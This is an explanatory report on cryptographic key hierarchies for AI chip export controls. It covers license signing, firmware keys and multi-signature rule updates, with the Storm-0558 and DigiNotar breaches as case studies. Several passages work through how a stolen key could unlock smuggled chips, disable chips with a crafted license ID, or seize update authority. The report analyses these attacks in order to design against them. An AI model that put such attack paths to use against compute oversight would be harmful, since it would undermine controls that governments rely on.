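# Key hierarchies that limit the damage from a compromised AI chip governance key

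## What AI chip governance keys are and what a stolen one allows

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China. Export controls apply mainly when a chip is sold. Once it has shipped, the buyer can resell or smuggle it, and the authorities may never find out. Researchers and a few lawmakers have therefore proposed controls inside the chip that would make it report its location, or stop working unless an authority keeps renewing its permission to run.

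Any such control needs a way for the chip to tell a genuine instruction from a fake. The regulator does not run the building where the chip sits, and the chip's owner may have the most to gain from a fake. The proposals use cryptography to solve this. A governance key is a cryptographic key whose holder can change what an AI chip is allowed to do, or vouch for what it is and where it is. Anyone who copies the key can do the same. The damage depends on how many chips accept the key, what it can authorize, and how long the chips keep accepting it.

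### Signatures, certificates and secure boot

A digital signature is a short piece of data showing that the holder of a particular secret approved a particular message. The signer generates two linked numbers. The private key stays secret. The public key can go to anybody, because working back from it to the private key would take an infeasible amount of computation. With $sk$ for the private key, $pk$ for the public key and $m$ for the message, the scheme consists of two operations:

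$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, s) \in \{\text{valid}, \text{invalid}\}$$

If someone alters a single character of $m$, verification fails. Without $sk$, nobody can feasibly produce an $s$ that passes verification for a new message. Signing does not hide the message.

Verification tests only whether somebody holding $sk$ signed $m$. It doesn't show when they signed or whether they were the regulator, a bribed employee or a burglar, so a license signed with a stolen key passes every signature check that a real one passes. A thief copies the key and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for months.

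A manufacturer can fix the public key in the chip, or fix a hash of it (a short fingerprint computed from the key). A key that the chip trusts directly in this way is a root key. A chip can also accept a public key that comes with a certificate, if it trusts the certificate's signer. A certificate is a signed message stating that a public key belongs to a certain party, usually with limits on the key's use and an expiry date. Keys that chips accept only because a root key has signed a certificate for them are intermediate keys.

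Secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on a chip's firmware, the low-level software that the chip loads when it starts. A small program that nobody can alter after manufacture runs the check and stops the startup if the signature is invalid. Old firmware with known vulnerabilities still has a valid signature, so chips also use rollback protection. A counter that can only go up records the lowest firmware version the chip will load. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, cites Nvidia's product brief for the H100, a widely used AI chip, as evidence that it has both features and a means of revoking keys.

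### Four kinds of governance key

The AI chip proposals share no standard list of keys, but the keys they need fall into four kinds.

A firmware-signing key belongs to the manufacturer. Secure boot accepts any firmware signed with it, so whoever holds the key decides what software the chip runs, including any software that enforces the other controls.

A license-signing key belongs to the issuer, the body or server that signs licenses. A license here is a signed digital message that lets a chip perform a stated amount of work. It is separate from the legal export license under which a company ships the chip abroad.

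A policy-update key signs changes to the rules a chip enforces, and these changes don't replace the chip's firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses one possible rule, a cap on the number of accelerators that can connect to one another. Not every design has a separate key for policy updates. Petrie would move to finer usage controls through a further firmware update, so whoever signs firmware would also control policy.

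A chip proves its identity with a device key, a secret unique to that chip. It uses the key to sign an attestation, a report about its identity, firmware or state, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key so that others can check the report. The manufacturer usually also has a key that signs certificates for the device keys. Stealing a device key lets the thief impersonate one chip, but stealing the manufacturer's certificate key is much worse because the thief can then sign certificates for chips that do not exist.

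### How a licensed chip decides whether to run

Petrie's paper gives the most concrete public description of a license for AI chips. It builds on offline licensing, an idea from two earlier reports. A chip halts unless it holds an unused license, but it doesn't need a live connection to get one. The owner of an isolated data center can send the regulator a list of chip numbers, even by email, and load the license files the regulator sends back. O'Gara and colleagues treat the mechanism as a future option, for when the risks of AI development warrant it or the users are less trusted.

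Each license is a small file, signed by the regulator, with three fields: the number of clock cycles it permits, the ID of the chip it is for, and the license's own ID. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely, which suits a scheme that only needs to switch chips on or off. His example license grants $10^{15}$ cycles. Petrie does not convert this to days, but at an assumed 2 billion cycles a second it would last a little under six days.

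After secure boot has checked the firmware, the chip goes through the following steps.

1. It looks in its local memory for a license and tests it. The chip ID must match its own. The license ID must be higher than that of any license it has used before. The allowance must be reasonable, and Petrie's example of an unreasonable one is a negative number. The signature must verify against the regulator's public key, which sits inside the firmware.
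2. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, asks for more licenses and refuses to compute.
3. If a license passes, the chip records its ID in secure memory and adds the allowance to a usage meter. The owner can then use the chip normally.
4. As the chip works, the meter counts down. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Most of these tests block an easy way to cheat. The chip ID stops a thousand chips from sharing one license, and the record of used IDs stops a chip from reusing one license forever. That record must sit in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests eFuses, which are on-chip fuses that change permanently when the chip burns them. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If we assume that each license burns one fuse and that a chip has 100 to spare, a chip using the example licenses would run out of fuses in about 19 months. Reboots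 shorten this further, because the chip loses any unspent allowance when it powers down and has to open a new license when it starts. Petrie proposes making each license larger. On the same assumptions, a five-year service life would need licenses of about 18 days each, not counting reboots.

Petrie describes a variant for chips without suitable memory. At each start-up, the chip produces a request containing a random number (a nonce), and the regulator signs that request. An old license won't match the new number, so the chip doesn't have to keep a record of used licenses. The drawback is that the regulator must be sent a message at every start-up.

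### What Petrie writes about a leaked regulator key

Petrie's paper briefly discusses what happens if the regulator's private key leaks. Chip owners who obtain the key can write licenses that their chips will accept as authentic. Petrie proposes requiring signatures on each license from several regulators, or from some fraction of an approved group, such as two thirds, so that a thief would have to steal keys from several institutions. He adds that the manufacturer's firmware-signing key needs the same care, and that an attacker might persuade an employee to add a backdoor to official firmware instead of stealing that key.

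Requiring several signatures makes the theft harder but does not limit the damage once it succeeds. The paper does not propose dividing the chips among different regulator keys or explain how to replace a leaked one. Its design implies that replacing the key would mean shipping new firmware, since the regulator's public key is stored there, and raising the rollback counter so that the old version no longer loads. A cooperative owner would install the update within weeks, but an owner running smuggled chips on forged licenses has good reason not to, and nothing in the chip forces the update. Petrie notes that a chip last updated before a firmware bug was fixed can go on using the flawed version indefinitely, and in the same way a chip that is never updated would go on accepting licenses signed with the stolen key.

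### Blast radius

The blast radius of a key is the damage that one compromised copy of it can do, measured by the chips affected, the powers gained and the time until the key stops working:

$$\text{blast radius} = \text{chips} \times \text{powers} \times \text{time}$$

Chips and time can be measured and multiplied to give chip-days. Powers are harder to count. Replacing a chip's firmware is far worse than granting the chip six more days of work, but there is no agreed way to say how much worse. The formula is therefore safer for comparing two arrangements of the same keys than for producing a score. It does correctly imply that if a design cuts any factor to nearly nothing, the damage is small however large the others are.

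A stolen key can be used to do damage throughout its exposure window, which runs from the theft until nothing signed with the key works any longer. The window includes the time before anyone notices the theft and any time that chips still accept the key after its owner has stopped using it.

A thief who stole the regulator key in Petrie's design could forge licenses for every chip whose firmware contains the matching public key. That could be the whole licensed fleet, since the paper describes no subdivision. The chip ID in each license gives little protection, because owners can read the IDs of their own chips and a thief can sign a million licenses almost as easily as one. The forged licenses would grant only permission to compute. The stolen key would work for a chip's whole working life if the owner never updated it. If the key worked on a million chips for 30 days, it could license at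 most 30 million chip-days (these numbers are illustrative and don't come from any proposal). The real figure would probably be lower, because a forged license is useful only to someone who has a chip but no genuine license for it. If the thief published the key, though, everyone in that position could use it.

### Unlocking chips and disabling them

Someone who steals a governance key can unlock chips that should be off, such as smuggled ones whose licenses have expired, or disable chips that should be running in a hospital, a bank or an AI company's training cluster. Governments that control exports worry mostly about unlocking, while buyers worry about disabling. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as backdoors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, and Nvidia denies that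 they could. The company has argued in general terms that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, as Taipei Times (2025) reported.

In a design where chips stop unless they hold a license, a thief who steals the license-signing key can keep chips running but cannot turn them off. A valid license can only add to a chip's allowance of working time, because the chip rejects negative amounts. Copying the key also does not stop the real issuer from signing more licenses. To turn chips off, an attacker would have to stop those licenses from arriving, by wrecking the issuer's servers or cutting the delivery route, and neither requires a copy of the key. The chips would also stop if the issuer permanently lost its keys.

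There is one exception, which Petrie does not discuss. To prevent licenses from being reused, his chip accepts only license IDs higher than any it has used. Somebody with the stolen key could sign a license with the highest possible ID and an allowance of one cycle. Loading it would disable the chip, because no genuine license could have a higher ID and the chip would refuse them all. The attacker would need a way to plant the file on the victim's machine, for instance through the manufacturer's servers if those distribute the licenses. The flaw looks easy to fix if the designer finds it before shipping. The chip could reject any ID that jumps far ahead of the last one, or use the nonce variant, which keeps no record of past IDs.

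In the opposite design, chips run until they receive a signed command to stop. A thief who steals the signing key can shut down every chip they can reach. An owner can keep a forbidden chip running without a key by blocking the command.

The other governance keys are less one-sided than the license key. The entries below follow from what each key signs, and no published test supports them.

| Stolen key | Unlocking chips that should be off | Disabling chips that should run |
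|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing | Yes, with firmware that skips the license check | Yes, with firmware that never starts, if the thief can get it installed |
| License signing, in a chip that stops unless licensed | Yes, with one forged license per chip | No, apart from the numbering trick |
| Policy update | Yes, by loosening a rule | Yes, by tightening one |
| Device identity | Indirectly: a diverted chip appears to be in an approved place, so its licenses keep coming | Indirectly: an honest chip appears to have moved, so the issuer cuts it off |

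### What exists in December 2026

The closest thing to a deployed governance system for AI chips is Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia service that covers chips' identity and location but not licenses. Nvidia presented it in 2025 as an optional tool for data center operators. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI to use it, so that they can show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip it sells for AI), according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. O'Gara and colleagues gave a similar number, more than 100,000 H100s, as an example of what a single frontier developer uses to train its systems. Nvidia has set no public date for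 the requirement to take effect and has not explained exactly how the audits will check location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out.

The service uses an open-source program on the customer's servers, which collects readings without changing anything and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. TecnoAndroid reports that it adds cryptographic attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), relaying The Register, describes a certificate that Nvidia installs in every data center GPU during manufacture and that backs the signature on the service's reports. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official told reporters before the release that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. A signal in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers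 in a millisecond and must travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometers away.

Fleet Intelligence monitors GPUs but cannot disable them or change their behavior remotely, according to Jacobs's description at launch in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Someone who stole the identity keys it relies on could therefore falsify information about chips but could not control them.

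The Chip Security Act, the bill furthest along in Congress, has the same limit. Introduced in May 2025, it would make chipmakers verify where their advanced processors are and report suspected diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the committee's text requires neither location-tracking technology nor remote shutdown and lets existing security practices count as compliance. Verification would need governance keys only if it used a signal from the chip. It could instead use a site inspection or a company's own statement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

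The bill is not yet law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill already contained it, but two days later Newsroom America described it as still being considered for inclusion. Lawmakers were still trying to attach it to the defense bill in early December, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard.

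Operating licenses remain a plan. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, will propose in 2027 to require licenses to operate advanced processors. Each chip would verify its license before connecting. In 2025, Foster told Reuters about a similar bill, which would direct regulators to write rules for stopping chips from booting without proper export licensing. Neither account makes clear who would sign the new licenses or with what keys.

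As of December 2026, no license-to-operate key system for AI accelerators is publicly known. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six, so engineering time alone probably does not explain why none has appeared. Chips that Nvidia has sold already use firmware-signing keys and device keys. The firmware-signing key is the most powerful of the four kinds.

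## Separating keys by the power they carry

In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware-signing key is more powerful than the license key because the firmware contains the regulator's public key. Someone who steals the firmware-signing key can bypass licensing without anything from the regulator. They can replace the regulator's public key with their own, sign the altered firmware and write licenses that the chip will accept, or they can sign firmware with the license check removed.

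Careful handling of the license keys does not protect against theft of the firmware-signing key. Suppose a regulator divides a million chips into 100 equal groups and gives each group its own license key. Stealing one license key then exposes only 10,000 chips, but stealing the firmware-signing key still exposes all one million, because the thief can sign an altered firmware file that replaces or ignores all 100 license keys. Petrie's proposal to have several regulators sign each license fails against this theft for the same reason.

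Petrie's 2024 design also gives the chip manufacturer a key that can override every licensing decision, even though he argues that manufacturers should probably not decide who gets licenses. His concern is that a company might want to avoid the bad press of refusing a customer. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents after deployment, equates the governance authority with whoever holds the trusted license-signing key. This is true only for chips on which no other key can be used to replace the license key.

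Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, removes the dependence by hardwiring the license public key into thousands of small circuits across the chip, which treat everything outside themselves as untrusted. A thief with the firmware-signing key could no longer forge permission to run, but could still take permission away. Petrie suggests that a microcontroller on the chip could carry the circuits' requests out and bring the licenses back. Malicious firmware on that microcontroller could drop the licenses, and the chip would halt once its allowance ran out. Hardwiring also means that if somebody steals the matching private key, no update can make those chips reject licenses signed with it.

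### The dominance order

One governance key dominates another if its holder, without having the other key, can do what that key authorizes or lift the restrictions it imposes. The AI chip proposals don't rank the four kinds of key this way. The ranking below is derived from what each key signs and where the chip stores its public half.

| Key | What it can override | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
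| Firmware signing | Any rule or public key stored in firmware, and any report that firmware writes | Only what the designer fixed in the silicon |
| Policy update | The need for a license, where that need is itself a rule | Firmware signing |
| License signing | Nothing above it; it grants running time within the rules | Firmware signing and policy update, unless its public key and the license check are hardwired |
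| Device identity | Nothing on the chip; it can mislead the issuer about one chip | Firmware signing, where firmware writes the reports |

The policy key ranks above the license key because a license requirement can be one of the chip's rules, and whoever can change the rules can remove it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo proposing AI chips with updatable rules, gives as one example a rule requiring an unexpired license for computations of a certain size.

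Identity keys are harder to rank because chips don't take commands from them. A thief who steals one can only deceive the people or servers that read the chip's reports. With the manufacturer's key for certifying device keys, the thief could deceive them about any number of chips, but still couldn't start or stop any. Firmware ranks above the device key because, if firmware collects the information for an attestation, malicious firmware can get a genuine device key to sign a false report. If the chip's hardware measures the firmware before running it, anyone who compares the measurement with a list of approved versions can detect the change.

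Exploiting a hole in secure boot gives an attacker as much power as stealing the firmware-signing key, which ranks highest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects that companies trying to avoid license costs or reporting duties will mostly modify firmware where secure boot is weak, disguise their workloads, or exploit flaws in the code that checks licenses. It considers these attacks preventable in principle with signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot.

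### How a flexHEG chip accepts new rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) is a proposal to put a small "guarantee processor" beside or inside each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor checks the chip's work against a set of rules that can be changed after the chip is sold. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part study of the idea. The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes how updates are approved.

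The processor holds a list of authorized signers, with their public keys, and a number $k$. When an update arrives, it does the following.

1. It computes a hash of the update.
2. It goes through the attached signatures. It skips any from a party that is not on the list, and any further signature from a party it has already counted.
3. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and that party's public key.
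4. It accepts the update as soon as $k$ different parties have validly signed. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the update.

Without the rule against counting a party twice, a single stolen key could supply all $k$ signatures.

The number $k$ can depend on the kind of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for changes to a parameter file within a specified range. They give no figures, but suppose there are nine approvers, and a whole-system update needs seven signatures while a parameter change needs five. A thief with five keys could then raise a cap on training computation to the top of its permitted range, but could not replace the code that enforces the cap. This protection depends on the permitted range. If the file accepted any value, the thief could set the cap so high that no workload would reach it, which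 would effectively delete the rule without the seven signatures needed to change the code.

An update can also change how the chip accepts later updates, by altering the list of signers or the number of signatures each kind of update needs. This power ranks above all the others, because a thief who uses it once no longer needs the stolen keys. With seven of the nine keys, the thief could sign an update that replaces the list with one new name and sets $k$ to 1. Every chip that installs it would then accept only updates signed by the thief. Even if the real approvers discovered the theft an hour later, destroying all nine keys would not help those chips. The chips would also reject a repair signed by all nine approvers, since none of them is on the list any more. If the thief's update also raised the rollback counter, the chips could not return to the earlier version. The exposure window would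 stay open until somebody replaced the chips.

Petrie and Aarne leave open how many signatures should be needed to change the list of signers. It has to be the largest number in the system. If five keys were enough to edit the list, a thief with five could add keys of their own until they had enough for actions that require seven.

Smaller design choices can also disturb the order. A chip owner might not install a stricter update, so Petrie and Aarne propose that each operating license specify the lowest firmware version it will work with. A chip running anything older would stop, which gives the license key a new power to disable chips. A thief could sign a license requiring a version higher than any that exists, and a chip that loaded it would halt. Petrie and Aarne don't specify whether the chip stores the highest version any license has required, which would determine whether the next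 genuine license could restart it.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the study, applies the same process to agreements between states. In its basic configuration, every approver must sign every change of rules, so a thief would need all of their signing keys to make a change. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and the factory would load their public keys during assembly. Each update would expire after a set time, such as three months, and the chip would then lock until it received another. A smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, could extend the current rules, so that one approver could not shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

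An extension looks like a minor power, but it can defeat a unanimous decision. Aarne and Petrie describe approvers who agree in public to a stricter update and then secretly extend the old one for use in some of their own data centers. Chips running on the extension cannot know that newer rules exist. A thief who stole enough keys to sign extensions could do the same. The report offers three partial remedies:

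- Extensions could need more signatures, although this makes it easier for a few approvers to hold everyone hostage.
- Chips could prove remotely which firmware version they run, although an owner could claim that some chips were lost in transit.
- Each approver could keep its private key in a device that puts a serial number on everything it signs, so that two conflicting approvals would be impossible. This would stop a dishonest approver but not a thief who has copied the key out of the device.

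The alternative to unanimity is a vote, in which any $k$ of $n$ signatures suffice. A thief then needs fewer keys to change the rules, and a state can be outvoted on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for the second reason. They say a state would need $n-k$ votes to be sure of blocking a change, but the correct number is $n-k+1$. If seven votes of nine are enough, for example, two refusals still leave seven, so blocking takes three.

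Only a mechanism that no update can change can limit the approvers' power. Petrie and Aarne discuss a fallback mode that nobody can revoke, in which the chip runs more slowly. With it, even a thief who held every approver's key could not disable the chips entirely. They also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. A thief could then unlock chips but not tighten the rules to disable them. Both ideas give up some ability to govern. If the fallback has a security flaw, nobody can fix it without the chip owner's cooperation, and a ratchet stops legitimate approvers from tightening the rules in response to a newly discovered danger.

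### Role separation in The Update Framework

Software distributors worked on this problem years before it came up for AI chips. In August 2008, intruders broke into systems that signed software for Fedora and Red Hat, two popular versions of the Linux operating system. Red Hat believes that its key never left the custom hardware that guarded it, but the intruders still used it to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Users' machines had no secure way to stop trusting those signatures. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) recounts both break-ins and treats the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to possessing the key.

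The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of the updater for the Tor anonymity network, divides authority over updates among four roles with separate keys. The 2010 TUF paper calls one of these roles "release", but TUF's current documentation, in *Roles and metadata*, calls it "snapshot".

- **Root** signs the list of keys for every role, including its own, and the number of signatures each role needs.
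- **Targets** signs the list of available files, with the length and hash of each.
- **Snapshot** signs a list of the latest versions of the other signed lists, so that nobody can feed a computer an old list alongside a new one.
- **Timestamp** frequently signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest.

A computer looking for updates fetches the timestamp, then the snapshot it refers to, then any root or targets list that has changed, and finally the software. It proceeds only if the signatures, hashes and dates are all valid. To install malicious software, an attacker therefore has to falsify the targets, snapshot and timestamp lists together, or take over the root role. Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with each role's stolen keys, assuming the attacker has enough of them to sign for the role and can answer the computer's requests for updates.

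| Stolen role | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Can hide new updates until one of the other lists expires |
| Snapshot | Nothing alone |
| Targets | Nothing alone |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Can hide updates and combine files that never belonged together |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Can install malicious software |
| Root | Can do all of the above |

The two entries of "nothing" make the scheme look slightly safer than it is. The timestamp role has to sign so often that a project will usually automate it and may keep the key on a public-facing server. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that some projects will automate the snapshot role too, and that the targets role may then have essentially full control over what gets installed. The four roles protect a project only to the extent that it stores their keys separately, and they note that dividing the roles brings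 no benefit if the same key serves them all.

The root role, which decides whose signatures count, corresponds to the most dangerous power in flexHEG. Samuel and colleagues define a key's risk as the probability of its compromise multiplied by the impact, and assign powers to keys accordingly. The root keys should be the best protected and least used. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal, so it is given the least power. The current specification of The Update Framework still requires support for several keys per role and a minimum number of signatures, except for roles that carry very little trust. If someone steals a targets key, the holders of the root keys sign a new list of trusted keys that leaves it out, and computers stop accepting the stolen key once they receive that list.

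Uptane already adapts the scheme for vehicles, using the same four roles. TUF's designers assumed that a computer's owner wants the newest software and that an outsider is trying to withhold it. The owner of a smuggled AI chip, however, may be the one withholding the update, because the newest root list revokes the stolen key that keeps the chip running. TUF can detect that its lists have expired, but its specification leaves the response to the software using it. A governed chip would have to stop working when its lists expire. Otherwise, its owner could keep using the old root list and the stolen key indefinitely.

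### The Storm-0558 intrusion

In 2023, Microsoft had separate keys for its two identity systems, one for consumer accounts and one for businesses and governments, but the separation failed. Each system signed tokens, which are digital messages confirming to a service such as email that a user has logged in. In May and June, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged tokens with a stolen consumer key and used them to read government email. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation that links the group to China.

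The flaw began as a convenience. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that customers had asked for a common service where applications could look up the current signing keys of both identity systems. Microsoft provided one but didn't adequately update the software libraries that were supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart. Exchange Online, its email service for organizations, then accepted tokens signed with either kind. If $K_c$ is the set of consumer keys and $K_e$ the set of enterprise keys, the service accepted a token $m$ with signature $s$ when

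$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, s) = \text{valid} \quad \text{for some } pk \in K_c \cup K_e$$

For an organization's mailbox, it should have accepted only $pk \in K_e$. It checked the signature correctly but did not check whether the key had any authority over that mailbox.

Because of the flaw, the stolen key could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The intruders used it against 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. The missing check would have stopped the forged tokens from opening the organizations' mailboxes, including those at the State and Commerce Departments. It would probably not have protected the personal accounts, because a consumer key is supposed to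 work on consumer mail.

A second failure was that Microsoft left the key active too long. The company created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But that year it stopped replacing consumer keys entirely, after the manual process contributed to a major outage, and it had no alarm to warn staff about old keys that were still active. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, it would have been useless by 2023, despite the flaw in Exchange Online.

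Nobody knows how long the thieves had the key, because Microsoft has been unable to date the theft. The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June, using detailed logs that it paid extra for, and told Microsoft. The company invalidated the key on 24 June, 40 days after the first known break-in on 15 May. It investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023 it published a post saying the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It later told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no such file, and it corrected the post in March 2024.

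An AI chip could easily acquire the same flaw. Designers like to reuse code, and a single routine that checks licenses, policy updates and firmware against one list of trusted keys would accept firmware signed with a license key. Stealing a license key would then be as serious as stealing the firmware-signing key. To prevent this, the chip can store each public key with the type of message it may verify, and the signer can include the type in the text it signs. Testers can then sign each type of message with every wrong key and confirm that the chip refuses them all. They need to do this before the chips ship, because the owner of a smuggled chip might never install a fix.

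## Root keys and intermediate keys

In the simplest arrangement, the regulator signs every license with the root key, which chips trust directly. The off-switch Petrie proposed in 2025 works this way. Its private key has to be available all day, and nobody can revoke it after a theft because the matching public key is hardwired. Adding an intermediate key reduces this risk. The root key signs a certificate for the intermediate key, which does the daily signing.

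### How a chip checks a chain

Suppose the factory stores a hash of the root public key in the chip, $h = H(pk_R)$. Each license arrives with the root public key $pk_R$ and a certificate $c$. The certificate contains the intermediate public key $pk_I$ and carries the root's signature $s_c$. The license $m$ carries the intermediate key's signature $s_m$. The chip runs five checks and rejects the license if any fails.

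1. It hashes the root public key in the bundle and checks that $H(pk_R) = h$.
2. It checks the root's signature on the certificate: $\mathrm{Verify}(pk_R, c, s_c) = \text{valid}$.
3. It reads the certificate's terms. They must allow the intermediate key to sign licenses, and the certificate must still be in force, which is hard to establish on a chip without a trustworthy clock.
4. It checks the intermediate key's signature on the license: $\mathrm{Verify}(pk_I, m, s_m) = \text{valid}$.
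5. It reads the license. The chip ID or nonce must match, the allowance must be reasonable, and the license must stay within any limits that the certificate sets.

Without the first check, anybody could generate a root key, certify an intermediate key with it and sign a license that passes checks 2 to 5. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, which documents an open-source security chip, describes the same attack on boot software. An attacker can sign a boot image with any key and attach the matching public key, so the chip has to rely on keys in its own permanent memory.

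That memory doesn't need to be secret, but the owner must not be able to rewrite it. According to a draft from the IETF (2026), the body that writes Internet standards, disclosing the list of keys a device trusts usually does no harm, but adding, replacing or deleting a key does. Storing a hash instead of the whole key saves space. The factory stores a 256-bit hash on the chips covered by Microchip's *Generating Root CA Certificate Hash*. The startup code compares it with the hash of a certificate attached to the boot image, then uses the public key in that certificate to verify the image.

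The third check blocks any use of a key that the root did not authorize. OpenTitan applies the same idea to its root keys. According to *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, the chip stores a type with each key, and a test key works only on a chip in a test or repair state.

### Keeping the root offline

An intermediate key lets the root key stay disconnected from any network. Suppose a fleet of 5 million chips has 50 intermediate keys, each of which needs a new certificate every quarter. The root key then signs $50 \times 4 = 200$ certificates a year. Its holders can keep it in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without releasing it. They can lock the HSM in a vault and bring it out four times a year to sign 50 certificates each time.

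If every chip needs a new license each day, the intermediate keys have to produce

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{86{,}400} \approx 58 \text{ signatures per second}$$

day and night. Only servers can do that, and they must accept requests from outside. The figure assumes one signature per chip per day. Petrie's 2025 circuits each generate their own nonce, so they would need many more unless one signature could cover many nonces.

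Because the root signs so few messages, it also has a wider choice of algorithms. Quantum computers may one day break the elliptic-curve signatures in common use. Hash-based signatures should resist them, but each key can sign only a fixed number of messages. The limit is $2^{15}$, or 32,768, with the settings that CHIPS Alliance (2024), an industry group, chose for its open-source Caliptra security design. A root signing 200 certificates a year would take more than 160 years to reach that limit, while a single key signing all the fleet's licenses would reach it in about nine and a half minutes.

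The table compares the two thefts. It assumes that each intermediate key's certificate limits it to an equal share of the fleet.

| | Stolen intermediate key | Stolen root key |
|---|---|---|
| Where the thief finds it | On a server that signs all day | In a vault |
| Chips affected | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Powers gained | Signing licenses | Signing certificates for new intermediate keys, on any terms |
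| Time until it stops working | About 91 days at most | The life of the chip, unless the chip can switch to another root |
| Repair | The root certifies a replacement, and the certificate travels with the next license | New silicon, or a spare root already in the chip |

If chips last five years, compromising the intermediate key exposes at most 9.1 million chip-days, while compromising the root key exposes at most 9.1 billion. The root figure is a thousand times larger because it covers 50 times as many chips for 20 times as long.

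Even with an offline root key, an attacker can trick or bribe the key's holders into certifying the attacker's own key during a signing session, without stealing the root key. The holders can also lose it, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the licensing key in several places, though each backup is another copy an attacker could steal.

### DigiNotar, an issuer without limits

The 100,000 figure in the table depends on the limits in each intermediate key's certificate. Without them, any of the 50 intermediate keys could license all 5 million chips, so a thief would only need to break into the worst-defended of the 50 servers. While its certificates remained valid, such a hierarchy could be easier to defeat than one well-guarded key.

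In 2011, the web's certificate system let any authority that browsers trusted vouch for any website. That July, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates telling browsers which websites were genuine, to issue hundreds of false ones (Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted at least 531). One was valid for every address ending in google.com, and browsers accepted it even though Google was not a DigiNotar customer. Somebody then used it to intercept traffic to Google, almost all of it from Iran. Fox-IT found about 300,000 affected IP addresses.

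DigiNotar kept its keys in HSMs, but this didn't help because the intruder controlled the servers that sent the HSMs their signing requests. The company discovered the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it didn't warn the public. The Google certificate was discovered only at the end of August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, which also disrupted Dutch government websites that held genuine certificates. The company was bankrupt within weeks.

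A chip regulator would face the same dilemma if someone stole an intermediate key. Revoking the key would cut off the thief, but also every legitimate chip that depends on it until another issuer takes over. The root could certify a spare key for each group of chips in advance, provided the spare is stored elsewhere.

### Nvidia's identity certificates

Nvidia already uses a key hierarchy for its products, but it works in the opposite direction from licensing. The chip presents a chain of certificates, and a server or customer checks it. Because the chip doesn't have to check anyone else's certificates, it needs no circuitry for reading them.

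A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the attestation steps for Hopper, the GPU generation that includes the H100. The checking software generates a nonce and requests a signed report from the GPU. It then requests the GPU's certificate, validates its certificate chain and verifies the signature on the report. Finally, it compares the firmware measurements in the report with approved values. The approved values have their own certificates. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the attestation result includes the expiry date of each of these certificates and, if Nvidia has revoked it, the reason. Someone who stole the key for signing approved values could make malicious firmware look legitimate without compromising any GPU's identity key.

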